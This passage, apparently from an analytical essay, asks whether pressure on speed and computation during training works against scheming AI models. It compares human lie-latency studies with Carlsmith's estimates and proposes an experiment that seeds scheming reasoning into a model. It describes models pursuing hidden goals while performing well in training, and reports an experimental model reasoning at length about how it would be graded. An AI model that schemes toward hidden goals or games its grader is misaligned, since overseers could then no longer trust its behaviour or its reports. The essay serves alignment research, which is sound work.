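If a model solves 80% of its problems, its success rate over 10,000 problems typically varies by about 0.4 percentage points by chance, four times the 0.1% in Carlsmith's estimate. A small disadvantage would be hard to detect in one such sample. But if it always has an effect in the same direction, it can add up over thousands of training steps, so slack weakens the pressure without necessarily removing it.

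Models that write out their reasoning have even more room for extra thoughts. If a model uses 25 tokens to think about a hidden goal and each token reduces its reward by 0.0002, it loses 0.005, or half a percent of the reward for a correct answer. If training doesn't penalize length, the extra tokens don't directly reduce its reward.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* proposes an experiment that would start a model off with a short passage of scheming in its reasoning, then train it about as much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a mild penalty on length. The essay gives a 75% chance that the scheming would survive.

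The author is optimistic about scheming for other reasons. Most of what these models know comes from human text, in which people who work hard on a mathematics problem rarely do so as part of a secret plan. A model also uses the same parameters for short answers and long reasoning. Speed pressure leaves little room for scheming in short answers, and the essay argues that good conduct there tends to carry over to long reasoning. If so, speed pressure could indirectly protect against scheming even when a model reasons at length. These considerations lowered the author's estimate of the chance of scheming, in the first AI systems able to speed up safety research tenfold, from about 25% to about 15%.

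A commenter disputed part of the evidence, describing an experimental OpenAI model that reasoned at great length, in many environments, about how its work would be graded. The author replied that some of those environments had tempted the model to break rules. Either way, training allowed a lot of reasoning that was not about the task itself. That is some evidence of slack, but it is weakened by the possibility that guessing how the grader works earned the model more reward.

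### How long a lie takes

Lying also takes people extra work, because a liar has to recall the truth, hold it back, invent something that fits what the listener knows, and watch how the listener reacts. In *Lying Takes Time* (2017), Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues combined 114 studies in which a total of 3,307 people gave true and false answers on a computer. Lies took about one standard deviation longer than true answers (d = 1.05, 95% CI 0.93 to 1.17), even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

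*Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) reports that, across 21 studies with 792 people, true answers took 1,019 milliseconds on average and lies took 1,205, which is 18% longer. This isn't directly comparable to Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1%, because the 18% is the delay on a single simple answer, while his figure is a share of all the computation a network does on an input.

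How much lying slows people down depends on what the lie requires. *Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments in which people saw a coloured square and either named its colour or claimed that it was another. Lying slowed them more when the experimenters told them to lie than when they chose to lie. It also slowed them more when they had several possible lies to choose from. A scheming AI that does the task well would have a delay near the low end of this range, because it has no false story to invent.

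Psychologists expect lying to get easier with practice and harder the more firmly the truth comes to mind. *When deception becomes easy* compared people who lied often, people who mostly told the truth and a control group. Overall, lies took 167 milliseconds longer than truths. This gap differed between the groups only when no cue reminded people of the task. With the cue, lying still took longer in all three groups. Frequent liars may therefore find lying easier partly because they keep the aim of lying in mind, and practice may not remove the rest of the delay.

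Verschuere and colleagues tested whether having less spare mental capacity impairs lying more than telling the truth. Their 21 studies strained people by, for example, giving them a second task, having them answer in a foreign language or depriving them of sleep. Lies took 186 milliseconds longer than truths without the strain and 147 milliseconds longer with it, because true answers slowed while lies took about as long as before. Eight studies found a smaller gap, two a larger one and 11 no clear change.

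This is a reason not to assume that general pressure on computation mainly affects deception, since it may slow honest work just as much. But the evidence is an imperfect guide to speed pressure, because only one of the 21 studies hurried people, and its result was too imprecise to show whether the gap grew or shrank.

Outside these computer tasks, the delay almost disappears. Suchotzki and colleagues cite two earlier reviews of interview studies, which found differences of only 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations, and *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* reports a third review, with a difference of 0.18. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute this to crude measurement, since interviewers often used stopwatches, asked few questions and did not press people to answer quickly. Ordinary conversation is also slow enough to hide a delay of a fifth of a second.

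People keep lying because a successful lie is often worth far more than the extra moment of thought it takes. A job applicant who hides a dismissal spends an extra fraction of a second thinking and may get the job. Carlsmith notes that deception also gets easier when the deceiver is much more capable than the person deceived, as when an adult bluffs against children in a game.

### How much protection speed pressure could give

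A job applicant's lie gets her something that the truth would not, but a hidden goal earns a program no extra reward in training. Even a small penalty on the extra reasoning that a hidden goal requires could therefore lead training to favor a program without one, if the two were otherwise equal. The persistence of lying in people is weak evidence against this, because people lie when they gain from it.

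However, the two programs may differ in other ways. A great many goals would give a program a reason to do well in training, so gradient descent might find a scheming program more easily than an honest one. Carlsmith takes this possibility more seriously than the argument from simpler goals. A 0.1% disadvantage could decide the outcome if the programs were otherwise nearly equal, but it would matter little if gradient descent found a scheming program first and had no easy path away from it.

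Speed pressure should protect most against deception when a model answers in a single pass, has little computation to spare, and would need long reasoning to serve its hidden goal. It should protect least when the model can reuse a stored conclusion, or when training lets it write at length without penalty. Developers could increase the pressure by limiting time and computation, but Carlsmith warns that this may amount to using less capable models. Larger models may weaken this pressure. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger thinks their extra computation lets training settle on simpler programs that run for longer.

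Speed pressure is therefore better regarded as a modest influence against scheming than as a safeguard, and it does not help against proxy goals. A program with a proxy goal can pursue it openly and do well in training without the extra reasoning that a hidden goal requires, and a penalty on computation may even favour such a program.

Researchers could use the experiment with a scheming model to test both effects by varying the length penalty from zero to severe. At each level, they would check whether the scheming had stopped, then remove the penalty and give the model unfamiliar tasks and plenty of time. If the scheming returned, the penalty had only suppressed the reasoning. If it did not return but the model pursued something its designers had not intended, the penalty had removed the deception and left the wrong goal.
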